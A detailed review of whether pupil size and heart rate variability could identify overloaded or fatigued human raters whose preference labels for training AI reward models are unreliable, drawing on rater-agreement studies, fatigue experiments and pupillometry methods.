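# Pupil Size and Heart Rate Variability as Signs of Overload in Human Raters of AI Outputs

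## What is a preference label, and what makes one noisy?

Psychologists have long used pupil size and heart rate variability (HRV, the variation in time between successive heartbeats) to estimate how hard a person is thinking. The pupil widens slightly when a mental task gets harder, and the heartbeat often becomes more regular under mental strain. Companies that build language models depend on people to read pairs of machine-written answers and record which one is better, but many of those records are unreliable. If pupil size and HRV change when a reader can no longer keep up, an eye camera or a chest strap might show which judgements to doubt.

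No published study appears to have recorded both pupil size and heart rate variability in people rating AI outputs and compared them with the raters' errors. The evidence for using these signals to detect overload in raters is therefore indirect, and comes mostly from laboratory research on mental effort and research on preference labels.

### From a choice to a reward model

A rater is a person who judges AI outputs, and a preference label is the rater's record of which of two outputs is better. *Tracing How Annotators Think* by de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), a study of how raters read, includes a real example in which a user asks for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One answer suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other mentions mayonnaise and mustard, adds that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon, and offers further recipes.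 The rater chose the mayonnaise answer. The label would be the same whether the rater liked the offer of more recipes, thought both answers were poor and just picked one, or had stopped paying attention.

The pair comes from data that the AI company Anthropic collected for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022). Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, chatted with a model. At each turn, they saw two possible replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. They could also mark how strongly they preferred it. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

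Developers usually turn such labels into a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number for how good the answer is. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. The whole procedure goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. To get from choices to numbers, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. In the form that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

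P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Only the gap between them matters, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. In that process a label that contradicts a gap of 3 pulls on the scores about twenty times as hard as a label that agrees with it. Slips on easy pairs therefore count for more than their number suggests, though the harm to the finished model depends on a good deal else.

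In the formula, the chance of error depends only on the gap and shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. For a given gap, it is the same for every rater and stays the same throughout a shift. This can describe averages well. Bai and colleagues found that the accuracy of a reward model trained on helpfulness labels closely followed the formula's curve.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues allowed for mistakes in preference labels. Their contractors compared pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip lasted a second or two, and a typical comparison took three to five seconds. The researchers reasoned that people make some errors at a constant rate, even when one clip is clearly better, and assumed that a rater answers at random one time in ten. Half of random answers are right by luck, so this assumption implies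 an error rate of at least 5%.

Other extensions let raters differ from one another. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes models that give each rater a reliability value, and criticizes them for keeping that value fixed across all contexts. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) interprets such a value as commitment. A rater at 1 follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and a rater at 0 labels at random. Using an overload signal would mean letting that value change from minute to minute. This would help little when two answers are close in quality, because fresh and exhausted raters alike split about evenly on them. Lapses show up in the labels on pairs where one answer is clearly better.

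### How often raters agree

Two people who choose at random between two answers agree half the time. Real raters agree more often, but less than one might hope. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students labeled 720 pairs from the Anthropic data, with two students per pair and "no preference" as a third option. The two students gave the same label 59% of the time, or 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice. Kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.40.

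Expertise and time help somewhat. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three experts with at least a master's degree judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time (kappa 0.43). In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, specialists averaged over an hour per comparison and agreed 71% of the time. In *SciArena* (2025), two researchers from closely related fields compared each pair of answers to scientific questions and agreed 82% of the time.

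Older figures are similar. Bai and colleagues reported about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers in 2022, which they called poor. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced its training data. The tasks and the rules for counting agreement vary too much for these figures to show a trend.

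An agreement rate also does not show why raters disagree. Two raters will agree 71% of the time if every pair has a better answer and each rater independently finds it 82% of the time. They will also agree 71% of the time if everyone sees the better answer in 42% of pairs and raters choose at random in the remaining 58%. In the first case, the disagreements come from mistakes that somebody could in principle catch, while in the second, no rater is making a mistake.

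### Taste, close calls and lapses

Disagreement over a pair can come from a real difference of taste, from two answers that are nearly equal, or from a lapse by the rater. Only the lapse is label noise in the narrow sense, which covers the part of a label that reflects a mistake rather than a considered judgement. Writers often use the term more loosely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, counts both mistakes and disagreement as label noise, though it treats pairs with several valid answers as a separate problem. The narrow sense is the relevant one for an overload signal, because someone who likes short answers will like them whether rested or tired, and an overloaded rater can't choose wrongly when neither answer is better.

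Differences in taste explain much of the disagreement between raters. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets of 10,000 and 12,000 pairs, with several raters on each pair. Raters disagreed by more than a slight preference on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and traced more than three quarters of the disagreements to causes such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. Differences in length played a part in about four in ten.

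But their tally probably understates lapses. The researchers inferred plausible reasons from the texts, and their scheme has no category for a rater who was not reading properly. A rater who skimmed and chose the longer answer would be recorded as preferring longer answers. The scheme's category for errors covers only errors in the answers, such as invented facts. Zhang and colleagues note that these can be hard to detect. Missing one may well be a lapse.

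People can disagree as firmly over professional judgements as over matters of taste. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among experts who tested AI for mental health to their different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot resolve. Disagreement sometimes comes from the question itself. Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.65% of the time on which answer was better overall, but 69.00% on which was more helpful and 66.53% on which was safer. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, separates systematic variation of these kinds, which a model can learn, from random variation.

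Close calls arise partly from how developers choose pairs. Lv and colleagues removed weak reports before the experts saw them and kept the two best for each question, because a model learns little from obvious pairs. This must have lowered agreement. Closeness also affected agreement in earlier work on summaries by Stiennon and colleagues, which Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) describe in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*. Researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed a comparison, agreement reached 95%, which suggests that many of the original disagreements were fairly minor.

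Asking the same person twice rules out differences between people as a cause of disagreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports on ten people who judged answers to their own ChatGPT questions and repeated the task three days later. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 pairs, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, and a change to "about the same" counts as a failure here, so not all of these are reversals. Still, roughly a quarter of the strong preferences were not repeated, and those are hard to explain by the two answers being close in quality. The experts in *SciArena* were far steadier, repeating their own choices 94% of the time after at least two weeks. The share of labels that comes from lapses evidently depends a lot on who is rating and what they are rating.

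*SciArena* also provides a nearly direct count of wrong votes. Its authors reviewed 133 votes from the platform's public users and judged 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% debatable and 9.0% wrong. Only one reviewer looked at each vote, so the 9% is itself a matter of opinion. It is still a rough estimate of how many wrong votes an overload signal might help detect, though some of them will have come from ignorance or carelessness in people who were under no strain.

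Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that inattention is the main problem. They examined scores on a 100-point scale, not choices between two answers. One rater gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of 44 such reversals on identical material to raters who had no opinion to report, and only four to confusion about the task or careless reading. They add that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks. This is fair evidence that a few lazy raters are not the cause, but a rater can pass a check and lose concentration ten items later. In a second dataset, where raters scored how harmful prompts were, demographic, psychological and behavioural traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency between raters, so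 screening people in advance would achieve little. The rater's state at the moment of judging remains a possible cause, but these findings don't show that it is responsible.

Dsouza and Kovatchev had students label the same material in two formats, once by comparing answers in pairs and once by scoring each answer alone. The items that caused sharp disagreement in one format were mostly different from those that caused it in the other, and the two sets overlapped by only about a quarter. The researchers attribute this to the task format, but momentary lapses by the raters would produce the same result, and so would chance, given only two raters per item.

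### Load, overload, fatigue and disengagement

People often confuse four states that a bodily signal would need to distinguish: load, overload, fatigue and disengagement. Load is the mental effort that a task draws from a person at a given moment. It rises when a rater has to hold two long arguments in mind at once, and high load is not a sign of trouble as long as the rater copes. Overload begins when the task demands more than the person can supply and performance falls as a result. Fatigue is a decline in willingness or ability to exert effort after long work, and a tired rater may struggle with a pair that was manageable in the morning. Disengagement is the withdrawal of effort because the task is too hard, too dull or too long. A disengaged rater may produce worthless labels while under almost no load.

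Researchers usually measure workload by asking people about it. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed for NASA in the 1980s, people rate a task they have just done on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers average the six ratings, sometimes after weighting them by how much each scale mattered to the person. The questionnaire is free, and researchers often use it to check whether a task meant to be hard felt hard. But it interrupts the work, relies on memory, and usually yields one score for a whole stretch of labelling, so it cannot show at which pair of outputs the rater lost track. Pupil and heart signals are attractive because researchers can record them continuously without the rater having to do anything extra.

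### What an overload signal would need

Pupil size and heart rate variability can identify bad labels only if three things are true. Overload must cause a bodily change that instruments can detect while a person reads. It must also spoil labels often enough to matter alongside differences in taste and close calls. Finally, the bodily change must be specific enough to distinguish spoiled labels from sound ones.

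Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Gooding and colleagues, for example, moved six trained raters from choosing the best of five summaries to ranking as many of the top ones as they liked, in a new interface. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46. The researchers attributed the drop to the heavier mental load and the unfamiliar tool, and agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last hundred items as the raters got used to it. Even if load caused the whole drop, that would show only that load and poor agreement go together across a batch of work. It would not show which labels were wrong, or whether the raters' pupil size or heart rate variability differed when they gave those labels.

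Specificity seems the hardest of the three to achieve. A rater who carefully weighs two close answers is also under heavy load, and her labels may be the best in the batch. If her pupils widen as much as those of a colleague who is lost, a filter on pupil size will discard both raters' labels. The same filter may keep the labels of a rater who has stopped reading and clicks on the left-hand answer every time.

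## Do tired or overloaded raters give worse labels?

Long sessions can make raters less accurate. The best evidence comes from people who score recorded speech in English tests, and no comparable experiment on preference labels appears to exist. Researchers studying preference labelling have recorded how people read, tracked their work over time and changed how the answers look on the screen. The results are compatible with overload spoiling some labels, but most have another explanation that is at least as good. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that strain on data workers could distort the labels models learn from, but it relies on evidence from content moderation and similar work, and acknowledges that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited.

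### How raters read before they choose

PreferRead, the dataset that contains the mayonnaise example, is the most detailed record of raters at work. De Langis and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data and paid 300 crowdworkers to judge ten pairs each, so that every pair had three raters. The screen blurred all the text, and raters moved the mouse over the words to reveal them, which let the researchers record what each person read, in what order and for how long. The method is a cheap substitute for eye tracking, but some people in the pilot complained that it slowed them down.

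Agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. This measure is similar to kappa but works with more than two raters. For a choice between two answers, an alpha of 0.25 means any two raters agreed roughly 62% of the time.

In 54% of trials, raters went back to a text they had already left. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%. In about 18% of trials, they looped back and forth between the two answers. Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, while those who disagreed looped more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315.

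The share of the text that raters read made no difference to whether they agreed. Raters who agreed had rested the mouse on 58% of the words, and those who disagreed on 57%. Even a careful reader would score well below 100%, because people pass quickly over words like "a" and "the". Raters tended to skip the ends of answers, especially answers they rejected, presumably because they had already made up their minds. The answers averaged under 150 words, and at that length skipping did not visibly reduce agreement.

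Looping and slow reading might come from a rater who keeps losing track of the answers, or from an alert rater comparing two nearly equal ones. The alert rater would also go back and forth, take longer, and quite possibly choose differently from the next person. The re-reading result fits this second explanation too. Of the raters who re-read anything, 74% returned last to the answer they chose, which looks like a final check by someone who has already decided, and people decide more readily on easy pairs.

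Raters agree less when answers are close in quality, for long answers as well as summaries. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts compared long answers from six AI systems, several of them about equally good. Agreement was substantially higher when the researchers looked only at three systems of clearly different quality. Similarity in meaning is a poor guide to how hard a pair is to judge, because two answers can be nearly identical except that one contains an obvious mistake, or have nothing in common and be equally useful. De Langis and colleagues' finding that re-reading was no more common when two answers were similar in meaning is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that hard pairs explain the results.

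Comparing raters on the same pair could separate the effect of hard pairs from that of overloaded raters, because those raters all face the same difficulty. If raters who were outvoted two to one had usually read more slowly than was normal for them, that would suggest a problem with the rater. De Langis and colleagues instead compared agreeing with disagreeing raters across the whole dataset, which mixes the effects of hard pairs, habitually slow readers and momentary overload. Their study is also a weak test of fatigue, because each rater read only a little over 3,000 words and the sample left out the longest tenth of items.

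Slow work has no consistent relation to quality. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) looked at crowdworkers who matched names to database entries. Those who took longer gave better judgements on some items and worse ones on others, while time made no difference on the rest.

### Drift and autopilot

Fatigue builds up, so its effects should grow as the work goes on. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels also grew, from 1.4–1.5 labels during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two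 batches. The trend was clear for two of the three students. The researchers interpret it as autopilot labelling, in which a rater keeps giving the same label without thinking.

The longer runs are weaker evidence of inattention than they seem. If the tweets came in random order and the students labelled every one correctly, the corpus's overall mix of labels would produce runs averaging about 1.6 tweets. A batch with 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive tweets would produce runs averaging about 1.85. A different mix of tweets, or a shift in where the students drew the line between neutral and negative, could therefore lengthen the runs even if every student was paying attention.

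The fall in agreement is harder to dismiss, but it has several possible causes. Its best predictor was the time between the first and the last student's label on the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. If the students worked independently, the gap itself can't have changed anyone's label, so it must be correlated with something that did. The researchers point to the university calendar, because the sharpest drop came in a batch that coincided with tests and assignment deadlines. All three students also labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times, which is odd if they were working separately. They may have been sitting together, and perhaps talking. If so, agreement was artificially high at the start, and part of the decline reflects a return to independent work.

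Neither faster labelling nor tweet length explained the drop in agreement. The students went from about 20 seconds between labels to under 9, but most of that change came early, while agreement was steady. Agreement dropped after their speed had levelled off. It also differed little by tweet length, with a kappa of 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest, though even the longest tweets are too short to overload anyone.

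Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports a much smaller drift in hate speech labels. The more statements people had labelled, the less likely they were to call the next one hateful or offensive. The effect was statistically significant but small. Raters may have grown tired and settled for the label that needs less thought, or the next message may have seemed mild after dozens of nasty ones. In a related experiment, Beck and co-authors changed people's labels by splitting the questions across two screens, so labels can shift for reasons unrelated to tiredness.

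The previous item can also affect a label. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three datasets that giving a label made a rater more or less likely to give the same label to the next item, and that a poor item could raise or lower the next score. This can happen even when a rater has just started. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) found that people judging whether documents were relevant to a search became less consistent over time. The cause could be fatigue, but it could also be a gradual change in the standard they applied.

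A shift in a rater's standards should distort preference labels less than scores. A rater who has become stricter since the morning is stricter about both answers in a pair, and may still choose the same one. But if the software places the answers left and right at random, a rater who has stopped paying attention and always clicks on the left produces labels that are no better than chance.

### Longer sessions

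Studies that track raters over time have trouble separating fatigue from practice, because both increase as the work goes on. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), raters became faster throughout the work, but mostly over the first 15% of the text. If practice improves judgement while fatigue harms it, the two effects can cancel out, and label quality will appear steady. An experiment that assigns people to longer or shorter sessions avoids part of this problem.

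Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, ran an experiment with 72 people who scored spoken answers from the TOEFL English test. The raters worked under four schedules, which differed in total hours per day and in hours without a break. Of the roughly 14,000 recordings, 5,446 were gold items, which have known correct scores and are mixed into the work to check the raters. People on shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate, more consistent and more productive. The best results came from a six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions.

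Because the researchers set the schedules, the comparison is causal evidence that long hours worsen ratings, provided that the four groups were equally good to begin with. Overall accuracy was still high. Scoring speech against a fixed standard is also quite different from choosing between two written answers, and the comparison does not show whether raters on long shifts were tired, bored or both.

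*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), a much larger study, found almost no decline. It analysed about nine million pieces of work by crowdworkers who described images, wrote questions about them or checked other people's answers. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions, but rose from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. The typical long-term worker on image descriptions worked about 23 hours in total. A worker's first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, so accuracy differed mostly between workers and changed little for each one.

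This is evidence against the idea that raters wear out over weeks, but it does not rule out worse work during particular hours. The workers could stop at any time, and the comparison excludes those who quit before 100 tasks. The analysis also followed each person from first task to last, often over weeks, so averaging would largely hide a dip at the end of each evening. The task was also easy, since workers only wrote a short phrase about part of a picture, so it was unlikely to overload them.

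The nearest equivalent for preference judgements is *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), a short study that also found no change. Each person rated 20 pairs of AI answers from 1 to 100, either as text or as speech, in an order that varied between people. Readers got faster as they went on, but their average rating stayed the same, which the researchers took as a sign of greater efficiency rather than less effort. But a rater who started choosing numbers at random around her usual score would also keep the same average, even though her ratings would be worthless, so a stable average isn't enough to rule out less effort. The text version also lasted less than half an hour, at about 79 seconds per pair.

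*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that the quality of preference labels fell by 0.08 per hour when raters chose between two answers, by 0.06 on a five-point scale, and by 0.03 in the paper's own format, which also records hesitation. The researchers randomly assigned raters to formats, but each group had only five people, so one erratic rater could account for the differences. They did not assign raters to different session lengths, so the hourly decline may have causes other than fatigue.

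Researchers also routinely remove the people most likely to show an effect. Broukhim and colleagues excluded 12 of their 106 participants for failing an attention check at the start. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete answer pairs, failed checks or other abnormal behaviour. This makes sense for getting clean data, but it means published datasets probably understate how often raters disengage.

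It is also not obvious which raters to remove. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) timed raters over 60 pairs of stories to watch for fatigue. The raters' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. At about 1,000 words per pair, the fastest rater read over 500 words a minute, about twice a normal reading speed, even if the ratings took no time. The paper notes that such speed might suggest inattention, but keeps that rater's data as a valid part of the range of human preferences.

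### Time pressure

Time limits push raters towards overload more directly, because they make a task more demanding without changing the text. In the experiments closest to preference labelling, they have done little harm and have sometimes helped.

In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked crowdworkers to judge whether documents were relevant to a search, with and without time limits, and compared their judgements with those of editors. Time limits improved quality, and 25 to 30 seconds per document worked best. In *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, Rahbariasl gave people 15, 30 or 60 seconds per document and found no significant difference in quality.

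*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) found a similar result when it tested debate, a proposed method for overseeing AI in which a judge reads arguments for competing answers. Judges first had 60 seconds, and several complained that they could not read all the arguments in time. Raising the limit to 90 seconds for half the questions made the judges only very slightly more accurate. The researchers then tried 120 seconds, and the gain from extra time was largest for judges who had no arguments to read. They concluded that a lack of reading time was probably not what held back the judges who had arguments.

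Very short time limits make labels less accurate. Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, randomly assigned 30 people to see photographs of dogs for a tenth of a second, one second or two and a half seconds before naming the breed. The limit affected accuracy less as viewing time increased. Performance stayed steady over 250 images, but with ten people per group the study could easily have missed a small decline. The paper also cites work by Walczyk and colleagues in which students understood a text better under mild time pressure and worse under severe pressure.

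That pattern would explain most of these results. A mild limit keeps people from drifting off, and only a severe one is more than they can handle. These experiments give causal evidence about time limits, but not quite about overload, because it is unclear whether 15 or 60 seconds overloaded anyone. In ordinary preference labelling, raters usually set their own pace, so someone who can't cope with a long pair can slow down, or stop reading and guess.

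### Longer answers and clearer layouts

Longer texts give raters more to hold in mind, and length itself also affects which answer they choose. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of legal work, the better answers were usually also the longer ones. In 300 comparisons, the researchers rewrote the worse answer to make it the longer one, then had raters return to judge the new pairs. They estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the original above-chance preference for the better answer. An overloaded rater might well use length as a shortcut. But the researchers point out that a good legal answer may need to be long to cover unusual cases, so a fresh and careful rater could favour length too. The rewriting may also have changed more than the length.

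Shortening the text is a more useful test of load. Rahbariasl's participants judged relevance at least as well from a paragraph-long excerpt as from the full document, and in most cases better. But an algorithm had selected the passage most likely to matter, which left participants with less to judge, so the improvement can't be attributed to the lighter reading alone.

The same problem affects the most relevant experiment on preference labels. *DxHF* (2025) describes an interface that breaks two answers into separate claims, highlights the important ones and links claims on the same point. The researchers had 160 people judge five pairs of answers with this tool and five with plain text, and varied which came first. Accuracy against reference labels was 66.3% with the tool and 61.6% without it. The gain rose to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers left out judgements made with full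 confidence.

Since everyone used both versions, practice and differences between people are unlikely to explain the result. How a pair is displayed evidently affects how many labels are wrong. It is less clear that the tool worked by reducing load. Some participants said it spared them mental effort, while others found the extra information distracting. The researchers did not measure load, and a language model chose what to highlight, so the highlights may have pointed people towards the right answer. Participants spent an average of 18 seconds longer per pair with the tool and judged more accurately, whereas in PreferRead slower reading was associated with disagreement.

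## How well does pupil size track mental effort?

Pupil size closely tracks the difficulty of a mental task when researchers average many readings in a laboratory. A single reading from one person is far less reliable, and flagging one preference label would depend on little more than that. The pupil also responds much more strongly to light than to mental effort.

### Two muscles and the brainstem

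*A Pupillometric Index of Operator Workload* (Beatty, 1980) describes two opposing muscles in the iris. The dilator, whose fibres run outwards from the pupil, widens it by contracting. Sympathetic nerves, which prepare the body for action, control this muscle. The sphincter circles the pupil and narrows it by contracting. Parasympathetic nerves, which are more active at rest, control the sphincter. The pupil can widen because the dilator contracts more or because the sphincter relaxes, and pupil size alone doesn't show which happened.

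Beatty linked pupil widening during mental effort to the reticular activating system, a brainstem network that regulates wakefulness. Electrical stimulation of this network widens the pupil by increasing sympathetic output and reducing parasympathetic output. More recent research focuses on the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells that supplies much of the brain's noradrenaline, a chemical that raises alertness. In monkeys, these cells tend to become more active shortly before the pupil widens. Cells in several other regions do too, so pupil size is a rough gauge of general arousal, and mental effort is only one of the things that raise it.

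The pupil's diameter ranges from about 2 mm in bright light to about 8 mm in darkness, and mental effort rarely adds more than half a millimetre. Even small differences in brightness can therefore hide the effect of effort. In *Replicating five pupillometry studies of Eckhard Hess*, de Winter, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021) showed people ten pictures, each with nearly the same average brightness as the grey screen before it. Pupils still shrank by about 5% to 10% within a second. On a 4 mm pupil, that is 0.2 to 0.4 mm, about as much as mental arithmetic adds. How much they shrank depended heavily on whether people first looked at a bright or a dark part of the picture (a correlation of 0.89 across the ten pictures).

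### From camera to millimetres

Researchers distinguish task-evoked dilation, the small, brief widening of the pupil after a mental demand, from tonic pupil size, the slowly changing resting size. Most laboratory procedures are designed to isolate task-evoked dilation.

An eye tracker films the eye and estimates the pupil's size many times a second. De Winter and colleagues took 2,000 samples a second, though pupil size changes slowly enough that far fewer would be enough. Their tracker gave sizes in arbitrary units, so they calibrated it with printed circles of known diameter. Participants often rest their heads on a support, because movement disturbs the measurement.

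The next step is to remove blinks, because a closing eyelid covers the pupil and makes the recorded size collapse. Software usually cuts out the blink and about a tenth of a second on either side, then fills the gap with a line between the remaining samples. In the experiments of *Luminance Matching in Cognitive Pupillometry Is Not Enough*, blinks took up between 5% and 9% of the time analysed. *Conscious processing of auditory regularities induces a pupil dilation* found very similar results whether blinks were repaired this way or every trial containing one was discarded. However, *Pupil Dilation Reflects Task Relevance Prior to Search* reports that a blink can affect pupil size for up to five seconds, so filling the gap does not remove its whole effect.

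Researchers then subtract a baseline, the pupil's size just before the item appears, measured over a window of 20 milliseconds to a few seconds. Some express the change as a percentage of the baseline, but this distorts comparisons between people, because the same 0.4 mm widening is 13% of a 3 mm pupil and 8% of a 5 mm pupil. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen (2018), in *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks*, warn that the use of percentages may invalidate some older results. Beatty cites evidence that dilation size does not depend on the baseline within the normal range, which favours plain subtraction.

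The baseline also has to be measured before the effort begins. In *Pupil Size Reflects Trial‐Level Variability in Imagery Vividness During Immersive Storytelling*, participants began to imagine scenes while they were still reading the instructions, so the researchers had to take the baseline earlier. The same problem would arise with a rater who is still thinking about the previous pair. Her pupils would already be dilated during the baseline, so the next dilation would look too small.

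Finally, researchers average over many trials, people or both, so that random fluctuations partly cancel out. The uncertainty of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent readings. There is no standard procedure for these steps. Mathôt and Vilotijević (2022) note in *Methods in cognitive pupillometry* that approaches vary widely between research groups and even between experiments by the same group.

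In a laboratory arithmetic experiment by de Winter and colleagues, pupils measured 3.96 mm on average before a task. They were 9.1% (about 0.36 mm) wider than this baseline just before people answered 7 × 8, and 12.5% (about 0.50 mm) wider just before they answered 16 × 23. The much harder problem added only 0.14 mm, while readings for the same problem varied between people with a standard deviation of about 0.3 mm. The difference is clear across 182 people because each average is uncertain by only about 0.02 mm. It is hard to detect in one person solving one problem because it is less than half the standard deviation.

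### The founding experiments

In 1964, Eckhard Hess and James Polt reported that people's pupils widened during mental arithmetic, and that the average widening rose with every step in difficulty. They read four multiplication problems aloud to five people and filmed their eyes at two frames a second. For each problem, they compared the pupil's size in the last two and a half seconds before the answer with its size just before the question. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who did some of the early work, suggested that readers see the effect for themselves by trying 81 × 17 in front of a mirror.

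De Winter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 182 engineering students, who read the problems on a screen and pressed a key when they had the answer. The table shows the average change in pupil diameter from baseline.

| Problem | 1964, before the answer | 2021, before the answer | 2021, largest size reached | 2021, three seconds in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 | 10.8% | 9.1% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
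| 8 × 13 | 11.3% | 10.5% | 16.0% | 9.3% |
| 13 × 14 | 18.3% | 11.1% | 17.3% | 8.2% |
| 16 × 23 | 21.6% | 12.5% | 19.2% | 7.8% |

The effect held up, but the rise from the easiest to the hardest problem was less than a third of the original. Five people are too few for a precise estimate, and the change from hearing to reading may also have affected the result. *Effects of Visual and Verbal Presentation on Cognitive Load*, by Klingner, Tversky and Hanrahan, reports a similar pattern of dilation for hearing and reading, but van der Wel and van Steenbergen report that difficult problems people heard produced larger dilations than easier ones they saw.

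The result also depends on when researchers measure the pupil. Three seconds into the problem, pupils were wider for the easy multiplications than for the hard ones. This was also true among the 65 people who were still working at that point on every problem. At the moment of the answer, the four original problems did not differ reliably. Pupil size in the window before the answer and the largest size both rise with difficulty, but each measure has a weakness. For easy problems, the window before the answer often includes the first moments, before the pupil has begun to widen. The largest size tends to be greater in a longer recording, even if effort is the same. Since raters take longer over some pairs than others, the choice of window could produce an apparent link between pupil size and difficulty, or hide a real one.

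Memory experiments give cleaner evidence because the researchers control the timing. Beatty describes one that he and Kahneman published in 1966, in which students heard strings of up to seven items, such as digits, waited two seconds and repeated them at one per second. Their pupils widened with each digit they heard and narrowed with each one they spoke, so the more digits they held in memory, the wider their pupils were during the pause. Pupils widened faster for four words than for four digits. They widened even more when students had to add 1 to each of four digits before repeating them, which also caused the most errors.

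In a 1967 follow-up with Irwin Pollack, the same researchers had people detect a visual signal while doing the digit transformation. Performance on this second task fell and recovered in step with the pupil curve from the memory task. This is some of the best early evidence that the pupil follows load, because the second task measures spare capacity without relying on the pupil or on people's own reports.

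In 1982, Beatty reviewed this research against Kahneman's three criteria for a measure of processing load. The measure should reflect differences in load within a task, between tasks and between people. Beatty concluded that task-evoked dilation met all three. The digit experiments provide strong evidence within tasks. Between tasks, Beatty's 1980 comparison produced a plausible order, with small dilations for matching letters and larger ones for difficult multiplication. But plausibility is a fairly weak test, since nobody has an independent scale for comparing the load of such different tasks.

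Differences in pupil dilation between people are the hardest to interpret. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen describe a study in which more intelligent people had smaller dilations during arithmetic and answered more accurately, presumably because the problems took them less effort. In another study, people with higher fluid intelligence had larger dilations while reasoning by analogy and also did better. A rater whose pupils widen more than a colleague's may therefore be struggling more or trying harder.

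The 2018 review covers many newer experiments on tasks that require people to update their memory, switch between rules or suppress a habitual response. Harder versions usually produced larger dilations. In the Stroop task, for example, pupils widen more when people must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen prefer to interpret dilation as a sign of the effort a person makes rather than the difficulty of the task. Effort usually rises with difficulty, but it can stop doing so once a task exceeds what a person can manage.

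Movement complicates some of these results. In experiments where people press a key on some trials and hold back on others, pupils widen more on the trials with a key press, although holding back is supposed to take more control. Raters also click to record a preference, and the click itself could widen their pupils.

### Fluctuations instead of size

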